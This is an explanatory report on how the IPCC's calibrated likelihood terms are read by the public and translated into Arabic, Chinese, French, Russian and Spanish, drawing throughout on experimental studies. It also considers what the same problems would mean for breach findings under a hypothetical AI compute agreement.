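# Translating Probability Words in Multilateral Findings

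## What calibrated probability words are and how their meaning is measured

In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, reported on the rise in sea level since 1901. Allan, Arias and colleagues wrote in *Summary for Policymakers* that human activity had "very likely" been the main cause of the rise since at least 1971. A reader in London might read this in English, one in Beijing in Chinese translation, and one in Cairo in Arabic. What probability does each of them take "very likely" to mean?

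"Very likely" here means a probability of 90% or more. It is a calibrated term, a probability word that a body has tied to a stated numerical range. A body's likelihood scale is its full ordered list of these terms and their ranges. Food-safety authorities and intelligence services have scales too. Most people prefer to express uncertainty in words rather than numbers, as Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) note in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. Words feel more natural, and an exact figure can suggest more precision than the evidence allows. Words also let authors who disagree about the figure endorse the same sentence. But people tend to assume everyone else understands the words as they do.

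The IPCC publishes its summaries in the six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. For each English probability term, translators have to find a term in each of the other five languages that readers will place in the same range.

The same difficulty would affect breach findings under an international agreement on AI. A breach finding is an international body's published conclusion on whether a party broke an agreement. Suppose states agreed to limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, and inspectors concluded from chip sales and electricity use that a company in one member state had "likely" exceeded the limit. Other states might impose sanctions based on that word, and the accused state would have good reason to look for the language version in which it sounds weakest. Most of the evidence on how readers interpret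 such words comes from climate reports, because the IPCC has used them for longer and more publicly than most other bodies.

### The IPCC's likelihood scale

The IPCC has seven standard likelihood terms and three additional ones that authors may use when appropriate. A footnote in its 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* gives their probability ranges.

| Term | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | standard |
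| Extremely likely | 95–100% | additional |
| Very likely | 90–100% | standard |
| Likely | 66–100% | standard |
| More likely than not | above 50%, up to 100% | additional |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | standard |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | standard |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | standard |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | additional |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | standard |

The IPCC took several reports to settle on its scale. In the first report, only the working group on physical science used uncertainty language, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on how the panel works. Moss and Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the third report. The current rules date from 2010, when Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues wrote the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, which was also used for the sixth report. The seventh report is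 still in preparation, and the IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft of its physical-science volume for August to October 2026.

The ranges in the table overlap. "Likely" runs from 66% to 100%, which includes the whole range of "very likely", and Mastrandrea and colleagues add that its lower boundary is "fuzzy". An outcome with a probability of 97% is therefore "more likely than not", "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely" at once, and an author who chooses "likely" has stated only a minimum probability. People don't talk this way in ordinary conversation, so a reader who sees "likely" will probably infer that the authors weren't confident enough to write "very likely", and will settle on something between 66% and 90%.

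The table in the 2007 report defined "likely" only as "> 66%", which left open whether its range overlapped with those of stronger terms. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, suspected that most people would find overlapping ranges counterintuitive and confusing, though they had no data. Other bodies have avoided the overlap. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) ends "likely" at 90%, as a table in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, urged the IPCC to adopt ranges that do not overlap. In a breach finding, the overlap would let the accused party cite 66% and its accusers cite anything up to 100%.

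### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC also rates its findings by confidence, which is easily confused with likelihood. A likelihood term gives the probability that something happened or will happen, while a confidence level, such as "medium confidence", describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and grade agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two grades into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high".

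Confidence levels have no percentages attached, and Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". "Medium confidence" does not mean 50%. For example, a fair coin is "about as likely as not" to land heads, and anyone can say so with very high confidence. If nobody has studied a question, the appropriate rating is low confidence or none. The guidance forbids authors to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know.

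In principle, authors should assign a likelihood only where their confidence is high or very high, and may then omit the confidence level. In practice, the two ratings can be hard to interpret together. The 2021 summary, for example, describes rainfall over land as having "likely increased since 1950", with a faster increase since the 1980s, and the sentence ends with "medium confidence" in brackets. A reader has to work out whether the bracket covers the whole sentence or only its second half. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes that the IPCC has not updated the framework since 2010, despite criticism that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

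Readers draw conclusions about confidence even from words that express only likelihood. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. People who read a negative term for a low probability, such as "unlikely", thought that scientists agreed less about the outcome than did people who read a positive term for the same probability. They also judged the negative statement to have less evidence behind it.

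Governments take these distinctions seriously, though not always for scientific reasons. Their delegates approve each summary one sentence at a time. According to *Uncertainty*, Saudi Arabia's delegate at the 2021 session repeatedly challenged wording that lacked a calibrated term or a number, while Germany's asked why one finding was described as "virtually certain" when it could have been stated as a fact.

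### How researchers measure what a word means

The simplest method is to show people a sentence containing a probability word and ask for a best estimate, the one number the authors most probably had in mind. A best estimate does not show how vague the word is to that reader, so many researchers also ask for a lower and an upper bound, the smallest and largest probabilities the word could reasonably cover.

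A membership function goes further. It is a curve that shows how well a word fits each probability from 0 to 1, in one reader's judgment. A value of 1 means that the probability fits the word perfectly, and a value of 0 that it does not fit at all. Ho and colleagues obtained such curves from 34 Canadian intelligence analysts by asking them to rate how well each of eleven probabilities (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) could stand in for a phrase. A cheaper method, which *Verbal probabilities* describes for terms in American intelligence reports, needs only three answers per reader. If L is the lower bound, B the best estimate and U the upper bound, the curve is a triangle:

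- between L and B, membership of probability p is (p − L) / (B − L);
- between B and U, it is (U − p) / (U − B);
- outside the bounds, it is 0.

The consistency rate is the share of readers whose numerical estimate for a term falls inside its official range. Researchers use it to measure how far readers agree with the issuing body about what the term means, which none of the measures above shows.

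Here are five imagined readers of the sentence "It is likely that the company exceeded the limit." The official range is 66–100%.

| Reader | Lower bound | Best estimate | Upper bound | Best estimate in official range? | Membership of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 55% | 65% | no | 0 |
| Boris | 50% | 60% | 80% | no | 0.25 |
| Chen | 60% | 70% | 80% | yes | 0.5 |
| Dalia | 70% | 75% | 90% | yes | 1 |
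| Emma | 80% | 90% | 100% | yes | 0 |

The average best estimate is 70%, well inside the official range, but the individual answers match that range less closely. Only three of the five best estimates fall inside it, a consistency rate of 60%, and only Dalia and Emma also place both of their bounds inside it. Chen's best estimate is inside the range, but at least one bound is not. The membership column shows how little the five agree with one another. Average membership is highest at a probability of 75%, where it is only 0.35. Ana's and Emma's ranges for "likely" do not overlap, since Ana's upper bound is 65% and Emma's lower bound is 80%.

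Different ways of asking tend to give similar answers for the same word. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989) studied 18 expressions by asking for single numbers, for ranges, and for the expressions that suited a given number. The results were highly consistent. The choice of score affects the results more. On the IPCC scale, a reader can miss the range for "likely" or "very likely" only by going too low, because both ranges end at 100%, and can miss "unlikely" or "very unlikely" only by going too high. A low consistency rate on those terms therefore always looks like a drift towards 50%, and only the estimates themselves show how strong the drift is.

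### What English-speaking readers make of the terms

Most later work builds on an experiment by Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), reported in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, aged 18 to 71 and three-fifths of them students, and paid each $10. Participants read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. "Very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" each appeared in three sentences, and "more likely than not" in one. For each sentence, participants used a slider to give their best estimate of the probability the IPCC authors intended, with a lower and an upper bound.

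The researchers divided the participants into four groups. A control group saw only the sentences. The "translation" group (meaning translation of words into numbers) also saw the IPCC's table of definitions and could reopen it at any time. The other two groups read the sentences with a numerical range printed beside each probability term. One of these groups saw the official ranges, and the other saw narrower ranges, five or ten percentage points wide.

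| Term | Official range (2007) | Both bounds inside range: control group | Both bounds inside range: with definitions table | Median best estimate: no numbers in text | Median best estimate: word plus number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% | 33% | 17% |

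The medians are closer to 50% than intended, a pattern researchers call a regressive reading. Half the people who saw no numbers in the text put "very likely" at 86% or lower, and a quarter put it below 70%. Readings of "very unlikely" were much further off, with a median more than three times the official ceiling. Many participants also put the terms in the wrong order. The average participant in the control group produced 1.8 reversals, such as giving "likely" a higher number than "very likely".

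The definitions table helped only a little. Across the four terms, the share of readers whose bounds both lay inside the official range rose from 6.1% to 13.5%, and reversals fell from 1.8 to 1.7 per person. These readers could open the table with one click and knew the study was about the meaning of the words, whereas readers of a real IPCC summary would have to find a footnote. Printing the numbers in the sentence helped more, but even with the numbers in view, best estimates fell inside the official range only 53% of the time with the wide ranges and 55% with the narrow ones.

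The wording of the test sentences complicates the figure for "very unlikely". To give each term three sentences, the researchers replaced "likely" or "very likely" with its opposite in four sentences and reworded them to match. Some became double negatives that a participant could easily misread, such as the claim that it is very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the awkward ones cannot account for the whole result. Still, context does seem to matter. When Ho and colleagues analysed the answers of Americans who saw the words without sentences, the membership functions put "very unlikely" at 0–15%. An average of earlier studies in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) is about 12% for "very unlikely" and 85% for "very likely", and the second figure almost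 exactly matches what the Illinois participants gave. The low estimates for "very likely" thus reflect how people ordinarily use the term, while the high estimates for "very unlikely" depend a good deal on the sentences around it.

In 2012, the same three researchers published a follow-up on a nationally representative sample of Americans, as Mother Jones reported in *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). To include more people, they shortened the questionnaire to two sentences for each term and asked for a single best estimate without bounds. Readings were again regressive, but they also varied with political ideology and beliefs about climate change. The Illinois study had found no consistent pattern of that kind. The word-plus-number format again brought readers closer to the official ranges and to one another, whatever their politics.

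In their 2012 analysis, Budescu, Por and Broomell treated answers of exactly 0 or 100 as missing, although 100% is a correct reading of "very likely". This is a weakness, because leaving out such answers can by itself pull an average towards the middle. When the researchers reran the main tests with every answer included, the terms still differed from one another, and readers in the word-plus-number group still told them apart best. In one rerun the formats no longer differed on average, but format could still matter, because one that raises estimates for "likely" and lowers them for "unlikely" can leave the overall average unchanged.

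British and Australian readers do no better than Americans. In samples of roughly 160 to 220 people, Ho and colleagues found consistency rates of 27% in the United Kingdom and 25% in Australia, even though participants could see the IPCC's table. The samples came from a larger survey in 17 languages, which found regressive readings everywhere. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* concludes that a body should not rely on the words alone.

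### Base rates and severity

The same reader may also give the same word different numbers in different sentences. One reason is the base rate, meaning how often events of that kind happen. "Likely" rain in London suggests a higher probability than "likely" snow in Cairo. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews work from 1986 in which Wallsten and colleagues showed that participants attached higher probabilities to an expression when it described a common event than when it described a rare one.

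Experts don't necessarily read probability words as the IPCC defines them. In a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one of them put it at 8 slopes in 100. All 10 answers fall outside the IPCC's range for the word. One explanation offered in the study is that people who know how rarely a given slope gives way may consider even a 10% chance high.

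Severity has the opposite effect. Weber and Hilton in 1990, and Harris and Corner in 2011, found that people read a term as a higher probability when the consequences were worse and base rates were equal. In real texts, severe events are usually also rare, so severity and rarity often push readings in opposite directions. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors that perceived consequences may change how people read the scale. In the 2009 experiment, participants gave "likely" significantly higher values in a sentence about extreme hot nights than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues attributed the difference to the vagueness of "most extreme", but conceded that severity could also have contributed.

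Both influences would probably affect how readers interpret a breach finding. If most parties keep to an AI agreement, violations are rare, so readers may take "likely" to mean a lower probability. They may take it to mean a higher one if the alleged violation is a secret and dangerous training run. The experiments give no way to predict the net effect, and two readers of the same sentence could easily adjust their estimates in opposite directions.

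## How the IPCC's likelihood scale is translated into six languages

Governments approve an IPCC summary in English, and the other five official versions are translations of the approved text. The English is checked extensively before translation. For the 2021 physical-science report, 1,891 experts and 47 governments submitted 78,007 written comments on the drafts, according to the preface of the IPCC's *Changement climatique 2021* (2021), the longer of two French editions. The online approval session ran from 26 July to 6 August 2021 and took more than 186 hours.

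Translators at the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather and climate, then produce the Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish versions. The WMO founded the IPCC in 1988 with the UN's environment programme. The IPCC adds each translation to its website when it is ready. National governments and institutions translate the summary into other languages, such as German and Swedish, but the IPCC "does not assume any responsibility" for the accuracy of those versions. The IPCC makes no such disclaimer about the WMO's translations, so readers can fairly treat their wording as the IPCC's own.

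The IPCC announced on 16 November 2022, more than fifteen months after the approval, that the summary was available in all five languages. By then it had released two further volumes of the same assessment. Some translations may have reached readers earlier, since all five carry a printing date of October 2021. A similar delay after a breach finding could mean that other states decide on sanctions before the accused state has an official text in its own language.

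The IPCC's account of the process does not mention anyone comparing the probability terms with the English after the translators finish, or any role for the scientists who wrote the report. The IPCC has an error protocol for dealing with mistakes in its published reports, but the preface to the longer French edition mentions it only in connection with archiving data, so it is unclear whether a mistranslated term would count as an error. Some visible faults remain in the translations. The Russian version, for example, gives the range for "likely" as "66–00 %".

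### The scale in six languages

Each version prints the likelihood scale in its fourth footnote. The table below compares the English terms with those in the five translations, all dated 2021: *Changement climatique 2021* in French, *Cambio climático 2021* in Spanish, *Изменение климата, 2021 год* in Russian, *气候变化2021* in Chinese and *تغير المناخ 2021* in Arabic. A literal English gloss follows each translated term.

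| Probability | English | French | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | virtually certain | quasi-certain (almost certain) | prácticamente seguro (practically certain) | практически достоверно (practically certain) | 几乎确定 (almost certain) | مؤكدة تقريباً (almost certain) |
| 95–100% | extremely likely | extrêmement probable (extremely probable) | sumamente probable (extremely probable) | крайне вероятно (extremely probable) | 极可能 (extremely possible) | مرجحة للغاية (extremely likely) |
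| 90–100% | very likely | très probable (very probable) | muy probable (very probable) | весьма вероятно (highly probable) | 很可能 (very possible) | مرجحة إلى حد كبير (likely to a large extent) |
| 66–100% | likely | probable (probable) | probable (probable) | вероятно (probable) | 可能 (possible) | مرجحة (likely) |
| above 50%, up to 100% | more likely than not | plus probable qu'improbable (more probable than improbable) | más probable que improbable (more probable than improbable) | скорее вероятно, чем нет (rather probable than not) | 多半可能 (more than half possible) | تزيد أرجحية حدوثها عن عدمه (its likelihood of happening exceeds that of not happening) |
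| 33–66% | about as likely as not | à peu près aussi probable qu'improbable (about as probable as improbable) | tan probable como improbable (as probable as improbable) | почти так же вероятно, как и нет (almost as probable as not) | 或许可能 (perhaps possible) | تقارب أرجحية حدوثها أرجحية عدمه (its likelihood of happening is close to that of not happening) |
| 0–33% | unlikely | improbable (improbable) | improbable (improbable) | маловероятно (little probable) | 不可能 (impossible) | غير مرجحة (not likely) |
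| 0–10% | very unlikely | très improbable (very improbable) | muy improbable (very improbable) | очень маловероятно (very little probable) | 很不可能 (very impossible) | غير مرجحة إلى حد كبير (not likely to a large extent) |
| 0–5% | extremely unlikely | extrêmement improbable (extremely improbable) | sumamente improbable (extremely improbable) | крайне маловероятно (extremely little probable) | 极不可能 (extremely impossible) | غير مرجحة للغاية (not likely in the extreme) |
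| 0–1% | exceptionally unlikely | extraordinairement improbable (extraordinarily improbable) | extraordinariamente improbable (extraordinarily improbable) | крайне маловероятно (extremely little probable) | 几乎不可能 (almost impossible) | غير مرجحة بشكل استثنائي (exceptionally not likely) |

The French and Spanish translations are closest to the English. Both use "probable" and "improbable" much as English uses "likely" and "unlikely", with adverbs to show the order of the terms on the scale.

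One term in the Russian scale, крайне маловероятно, translates both "extremely unlikely" (0–5%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%), so a reader cannot tell which range applies. The ambiguity does little practical harm, because the probability is at most 5% either way. It would do more harm in a finding about a very dangerous event, where the difference between a 5% and a 1% chance could determine what a government does.

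Russian also blurs the distinction between likelihood and confidence, because it uses the same root for both. A confidence level is степень достоверности, roughly "degree of certainty", and "virtually certain" is практически достоверно. In the paragraph on ocean warming, the root appears first in the term for a probability of at least 99% and then, two sentences later, in a grade for evidence. The French footnote creates a milder confusion. It explains the square brackets around numerical ranges as a 90% "intervalle de confiance", which is unrelated to the "degré de confiance" defined a few lines earlier.

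The middle term of the scale, "about as likely as not" (33–66%), is awkward in several languages. The Spanish version drops "about", which makes the range sound like an even chance. The Russian term, taken literally, sounds like slightly less than an even chance. The Chinese 或许可能, "perhaps possible", loses the comparison. Readers could easily take it as an admission that nobody knows, and the IPCC's guidance forbids using "about as likely as not" in that sense.

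Arabic has a good equivalent for "likely" in مرجحة, which comes from a verb for tipping a balance and so suggests that one side outweighs the other. Its phrase for "very unlikely" is ambiguous, however, because it puts غير ("not") in front of the whole phrase for "very likely". It should mean "to a large extent unlikely", but a reader could take it to mean "not likely to a large extent", which allows any probability up to 90%. "Extremely unlikely" has the same ambiguity, though readers can resolve both by checking the footnote.

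### "Unlikely" as "impossible" in Chinese

The most serious fault in the table is the Chinese term for "unlikely", 不可能 (bù kěnéng), which means "impossible" in everyday Chinese. Speakers would normally say 不太可能, "not very possible", to mean "unlikely". The Chinese version of the 2007 report already used 不可能 for "unlikely", and the 2021 summary still does. So does a longer Chinese edition of *气候变化2021*, which the IPCC published after the UN climate conference of November 2021.

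The term probably arose by analogy with English, which turns "likely" into its opposite by adding "un-". If 可能 translates "likely", then adding 不 ("not") seems to give "unlikely". But 可能 also means "possible", whose opposite is "impossible", so the choice of word in the upper half of the scale led to the error in the lower half.

Paragraph B.1.2 of the 2021 summary gives the chance that global warming will exceed 2°C this century under five emissions scenarios. In the low-emissions scenario, where carbon dioxide emissions fall to net zero around or after 2050, the English text describes this as "unlikely", which means a chance of up to one in three. The Chinese translation is 不可能超过2°C, which an ordinary reader would take to mean that warming cannot exceed 2°C.

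The table just above that paragraph contradicts this reading. For the same scenario, it gives a "very likely" range of 1.3°C to 2.4°C of warming by the last two decades of the century, with a best estimate of 1.8°C, and a range of 1.3°C to 2.2°C for the middle of the century. A Chinese reader who compared the sentence with the table would notice that the outcome described as impossible is well inside the expected range, but someone who read only the sentence would conclude that a low-emissions policy removes the risk.

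The same word also upsets the order of the scale. Each step down from "unlikely" should express a lower probability, as it does in English. In Chinese, the first step is already "impossible", and the lower terms 很不可能 and 极不可能 literally mean "very impossible" and "extremely impossible". Most readers will probably understand that the adverbs are meant to strengthen the word, but they cannot lower the probability of an event already described as impossible.

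A reader who ranked the four terms at the bottom of the scale by their everyday meaning would place the one for 0–33% below the one for 0–1%. The term for 0–1% is 几乎不可能, "almost impossible", and in ordinary usage something almost impossible can still happen.

In paragraph B.1.2, the Chinese translation removes a distinction that matters for policy. In English, warming above 2°C is "extremely unlikely" (a probability of at most 5%) under the scenario with very low emissions, but only "unlikely" (up to 33%) under the scenario with low emissions. This difference gives governments a reason to prefer the stricter scenario. In Chinese, the two terms are 极不可能 and 不可能, so both scenarios seem to rule out warming above 2°C.

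The error can also make the news sound worse. The English text of paragraph A.3.1 describes some of the hot extremes of the past decade as "extremely unlikely" without human influence. The Chinese again uses 极不可能, which seems to exclude the remaining chance of up to 5% that the events would have happened anyway, and so makes the case for human influence look stronger.

A Chinese reader can find the correct ranges in the footnote, but a definitions table helped the English speakers in the Illinois experiment only a little. Context may also help, since few people expect scientists to call a future temperature impossible. Researchers have run experiments to test how Chinese readers interpret the word.

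Replacing 不可能 with 不太可能 would improve the translation, but anyone comparing reports might think the science had changed unless the IPCC explained the new wording. The IPCC's next opportunity to make and explain the change is the seventh assessment.

### One word for "likely" and "possible"

可能 causes difficulty even without a negative in front of it, because it is both the calibrated term for 66–100% and the ordinary Chinese word for "possible", "may" and "might". Part B of the English summary by Allan and colleagues is headed "Possible Climate Futures", and the Chinese heading is 可能的未来气候. A reader who took 可能 as the calibrated term would expect part B to describe likely futures. But it covers five scenarios, from very low emissions to very high ones, and the IPCC does not say how probable any of them is.

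Other passages of the IPCC's Chinese text mix the two senses in ways that are harder to spot:

- A figure caption describes the warm period about 125,000 years ago. In the Russian and Arabic versions, as in English, it is the next "candidate" for a time of higher temperatures. In Chinese it 可能 was such a time, which looks exactly like a calibrated statement.
- Paragraph C.3.2 deals with outcomes of low probability and high impact, such as a sudden collapse of ice sheets. The Chinese says that they 可能会 occur, meaning that they could. With 可能 in its calibrated sense, the sentence would make a low-probability outcome likely.
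- In paragraph C.1.2, the climate of a particular place 可能 become colder in the near term. The point is only that local cooling would be compatible with global warming.

The IPCC italicizes calibrated terms in every version, so an italic 可能 means 66–100% and an upright one means "possible". Italics are a weak signal in Chinese because Chinese printing has no traditional italic. Software slants the characters instead, and readers may not notice the slant or know what it means. Italics also disappear when someone copies a sentence into plain text, reads it aloud or quotes it in a newspaper that drops the formatting.

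English loses less than Chinese when the italics are dropped. The finding that rainfall over land has "likely increased since 1950" still contains the word "likely", which English speakers don't confuse with "possibly". In Chinese, the phrase is 可能已经增加, which without italics reads most naturally as "may have increased". That is compatible with almost any probability, so readers lose the finding's 66% minimum.

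可能 may also sound weaker than the term below it, 多半可能, which translates "more likely than not" (above 50%). In everyday speech 多半 means "most probably", so readers could easily take 多半可能 to be stronger than 可能, although its range starts 16 percentage points lower. The upper half of the scale would then be out of order too, though far less badly than the lower half.

Both problems would matter a great deal in a breach finding. If inspectors judged it "likely" that a company had exceeded its computing limit, and the Chinese translation followed the IPCC's scale, readers of a news report without italics would learn that the company "may" have exceeded the limit. That sounds more like a suspicion than grounds for sanctions. If the inspectors judged a breach "unlikely", the Chinese would seem to clear the company completely. If they wrote that the chips were "unlikely" to have served any other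 purpose, it would sound like proof of guilt. Whether the English or the Chinese version prevailed would then be a legal question.

### Terms that differ between the footnote and the text

A translated scale helps only if the translators use its terms in the findings. The IPCC's Arabic version often uses other expressions instead, replacing several terms from its own footnote in the first few paragraphs of the findings.

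| Finding | English term | Term in the Arabic footnote | Wording in the Arabic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss caused by humans was the main driver of cooling in the lower stratosphere | extremely likely | مرجحة للغاية | من المرجح جدا ("very likely") |
| Human influence contributed to changes in ocean salinity | extremely likely | مرجحة للغاية | من المرجح جدًا ("very likely") |
| Human influence is the main driver of warming in the upper ocean | extremely likely | مرجحة للغاية | من المرجح جدا ("very likely") |
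| Human influence contributed to the shift of a southern jet stream | very likely | مرجحة إلى حد كبير | من المحتمل جدًا ("very probable") |
| Human influence was the main driver of sea-level rise since at least 1971 | very likely | مرجحة إلى حد كبير | على الأرجح ("most probably") |

None of the expressions in the last column appears in the footnote. A reader who looks up من المرجح جدا will not find it, and will probably settle on the closest match in meaning, the term for "very likely". The minimum probability then drops from 95% to 90%. This loss is small, but it occurs in three findings about human responsibility for climate change.

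The last row shows the sentence about sea level. The English has "very likely", and the French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese versions use the matching terms from their own footnotes. The Arabic uses على الأرجح, a common phrase for "probably" or "most likely" that is not on the scale. The most closely related term in the Arabic footnote is مرجحة, which stands for 66–100%. An Arabic reader could therefore reasonably conclude that the IPCC puts the probability at 66% or more, while the other five versions put it at 90% or more.

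The translators clearly had the right term available, since the paragraph on glaciers, sea ice and snow uses the footnote's term for "very likely", مرجح إلى حد كبير, three times. The mixture of terms suggests that several people worked on the text, or that nobody compared the finished findings with the scale, or both. A computer search for the ten footnote terms would have revealed most of the departures.

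The Chinese translation has a few lapses of the same kind. The heading of section C.3 mentions warming far above the assessed 极可能 ("extremely likely") range, but the first paragraph under it correctly calls the same range 很可能 ("very likely"). The heading therefore implies a 95% range, which is wider than the correct 90% range. The same section also translates "low-likelihood", which the report uses for outcomes such as ice-sheet collapse, in three ways, as 低概率, 小概率 and 低可能性. All three are understandable, but a reader may wonder whether they differ in meaning.

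Even a correctly translated term can apply to the wrong part of a sentence. Paragraph A.1.3 divides the warming since the nineteenth century among four causes. In English, a single "It is likely that" applies to all four: greenhouse gases, other human factors, natural factors and the climate's own variability. The Spanish version keeps this structure by repeating *que* ("that") before each of them. In Chinese, 可能 stands next to the verb for greenhouse gases only, and the other three figures follow as plain statements of fact. The French text gives "likely" ranges for the first two causes but states the ranges for the other two without that qualifier. A reader of the Chinese or French version could take the estimate for natural factors, between –0.1°C and +0.1°C, to be more certain than the one for greenhouse gases, although the English text gives both the same likelihood.

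Printing numbers beside the words would prevent some of these errors, but numbers can be misprinted too. Besides the "66–00 %" in its footnote, the IPCC's Russian text gives the range for ocean surface warming as 0.6–1.01°C, where the other versions have 0.68–1.01°C. A missing digit is easier to find than a wrong adverb, because a checker can compare numbers across versions without knowing the languages.

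### Changes between editions, and an unofficial alternative

Some terms also vary between editions. The 2021 Spanish summary calls a probability of 0–1% *extraordinariamente improbable*, while another Spanish edition uses *excepcionalmente improbable*, which is closer to the English "exceptionally". In French, "virtually certain" is *quasi-certain* in the 2021 summary and *quasiment certain* elsewhere. Hardly anyone would assign different probabilities to the two terms in either pair.

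The changes still cause trouble for people who work with the texts over many years. Someone who searches a series of French reports for *quasi-certain* will miss the findings that used the other form. Lawyers tend to assume that drafters change a word to change the meaning, so in a series of breach findings an accused party could argue that *excepcionalmente* and *extraordinariamente* stand for different degrees of doubt. A fixed list of terms would remove that argument, but the terms would have to be accurate, since fixing a list could also preserve errors. The Chinese 不可能 is the one term in the table that is plainly wrong and has stayed the same since 2007.

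The Japanese government avoided that problem in its translation of the summary by Allan and colleagues. Japanese is not a UN language, so Japan's education ministry and meteorological agency made the translation themselves, and they state on it that it is not an official IPCC translation. Their terms mostly describe a possibility as high or low. "Likely" is 可能性が高い ("the possibility is high"), and "unlikely" is 可能性が低い ("the possibility is low"). Adding an adverb before the adjective strengthens either term.

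This Japanese wording avoids both of the Chinese problems. "Unlikely" cannot be mistaken for "impossible", because a low possibility is still a possibility. Readers can also tell the calibrated terms from the ordinary word for "possible" without italics, because each one contains "high" or "low". Chinese could use the same solution, since 可能性 is also a Chinese word and the Chinese footnote already uses it for "likelihood" when introducing the scale.

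## How members of the public read the same terms in different languages

In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) asked 84 students in eastern China what probability they thought 不可能, the IPCC's Chinese translation of "unlikely", expressed. Just over half (51%) answered zero, meaning that the event cannot happen. The researchers concluded that the translation was simply an error.

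The consistency rate would not have revealed this error. The official range for "unlikely" is 0–33%, so an answer of zero counts as correct even though the reader has missed that an "unlikely" event could still happen.

English speakers don't always treat "unlikely" as the IPCC does either. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* reports an experiment in which participants saw a graph of projected sea-level rise and chose an amount that was "unlikely". Most chose amounts outside the range of the models, above 1 metre or below 0.1 metres. They did not do this when the phrase was "a small probability". An English reader may therefore also reserve "unlikely" for outcomes that scientists hardly expect, though the English word still allows that they could happen.

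### British and Chinese readers

Harris and colleagues tested all seven terms on the standard IPCC scale. They gave the English terms to 110 first-year psychology students at University College London, and the terms from the Chinese version of the IPCC's 2007 report to 84 Chinese first-year psychology students. The Chinese students also saw a better translation of "unlikely", 不大可能 ("not very possible"), which the researchers used instead of the report's 不可能 ("not possible") in all their comparisons with the British students.

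Students saw the terms one at a time in random order. For each term, they imagined that an expert had used it to describe a future event, and gave their best estimate of the event's probability from 0 to 100. They saw the terms without a sentence about the climate or a table of definitions, because the researchers wanted to know how people naturally understood the words.

Students at two universities might differ for reasons unrelated to language, so the researchers repeated the experiment with visitors to Hyde Park in London and Quancheng Park in the Chinese city of Jinan. The visitors answered on paper and were not asked about 不可能.

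| | London students | Shandong students | London park | Jinan park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 110 | 84 | 80 | 105 |
| Average distance of estimates from 50% (percentage points) | 32.0 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 18.8 |
| Share who put all seven terms in the intended order | 37% | 6% | 20% | 9% |

Both nationalities read the terms regressively, meaning closer to 50% than their definitions, but the Chinese did so more, especially at the top of the scale. The median reading of "virtually certain" (defined as at least 99%) was 86.5% among the Chinese students and 80% among people in the Jinan park. In both groups, the median was 70% for "very likely" (at least 90%) and 50% for "likely" (at least 66%).

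At least half of the Chinese readers in each study took "likely" (可能) to mean an even chance or less. The median for "likely" was the same as for "about as likely as not", which is a separate step on the scale.

The Chinese students also disagreed more with one another. The middle half of their answers to a term spanned 26 percentage points on average, compared with 13 for the British students. With only seven terms to compare, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the parks, the British answers varied more than the Chinese ones for terms at the low end. One woman in London, thinking aloud, said she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded very positive.

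The figures for the order of the terms look worse than they are, because readers failed the test if they gave two terms the same number, not just if they reversed them. The medians for 可能 and for the Chinese "about as likely as not" were equal, so that pair probably caused many of the Chinese failures. Most British readers failed too. Only four British students and one visitor to Hyde Park gave estimates within all seven official IPCC ranges, and no Chinese participant did.

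The gap between the countries was smaller in the parks. The British and Chinese averages differed in their distance from 50% by about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 among the students. The British figure was 8 points lower than in the student study, while the Chinese figure barely changed, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on which British people take part. The two park samples were also less alike than the two student samples. The Jinan visitors were older on average, and 83% of them had a degree, compared with 54% in London. Once the researchers allowed for age, sex and education, the gap in the parks was no longer statistically significant.

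But that average combines two opposite results. The Chinese visitors read the high terms much more regressively than the British visitors did, but the British read "very unlikely" more regressively, and fewer British visitors placed it in its official range. When the researchers left out "very unlikely", the overall difference became significant again. The results point to a problem with particular words, mostly those for high probabilities, rather than a general Chinese tendency to choose numbers near 50%, which would have affected both ends of the scale.

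### Regressive readings in 17 languages

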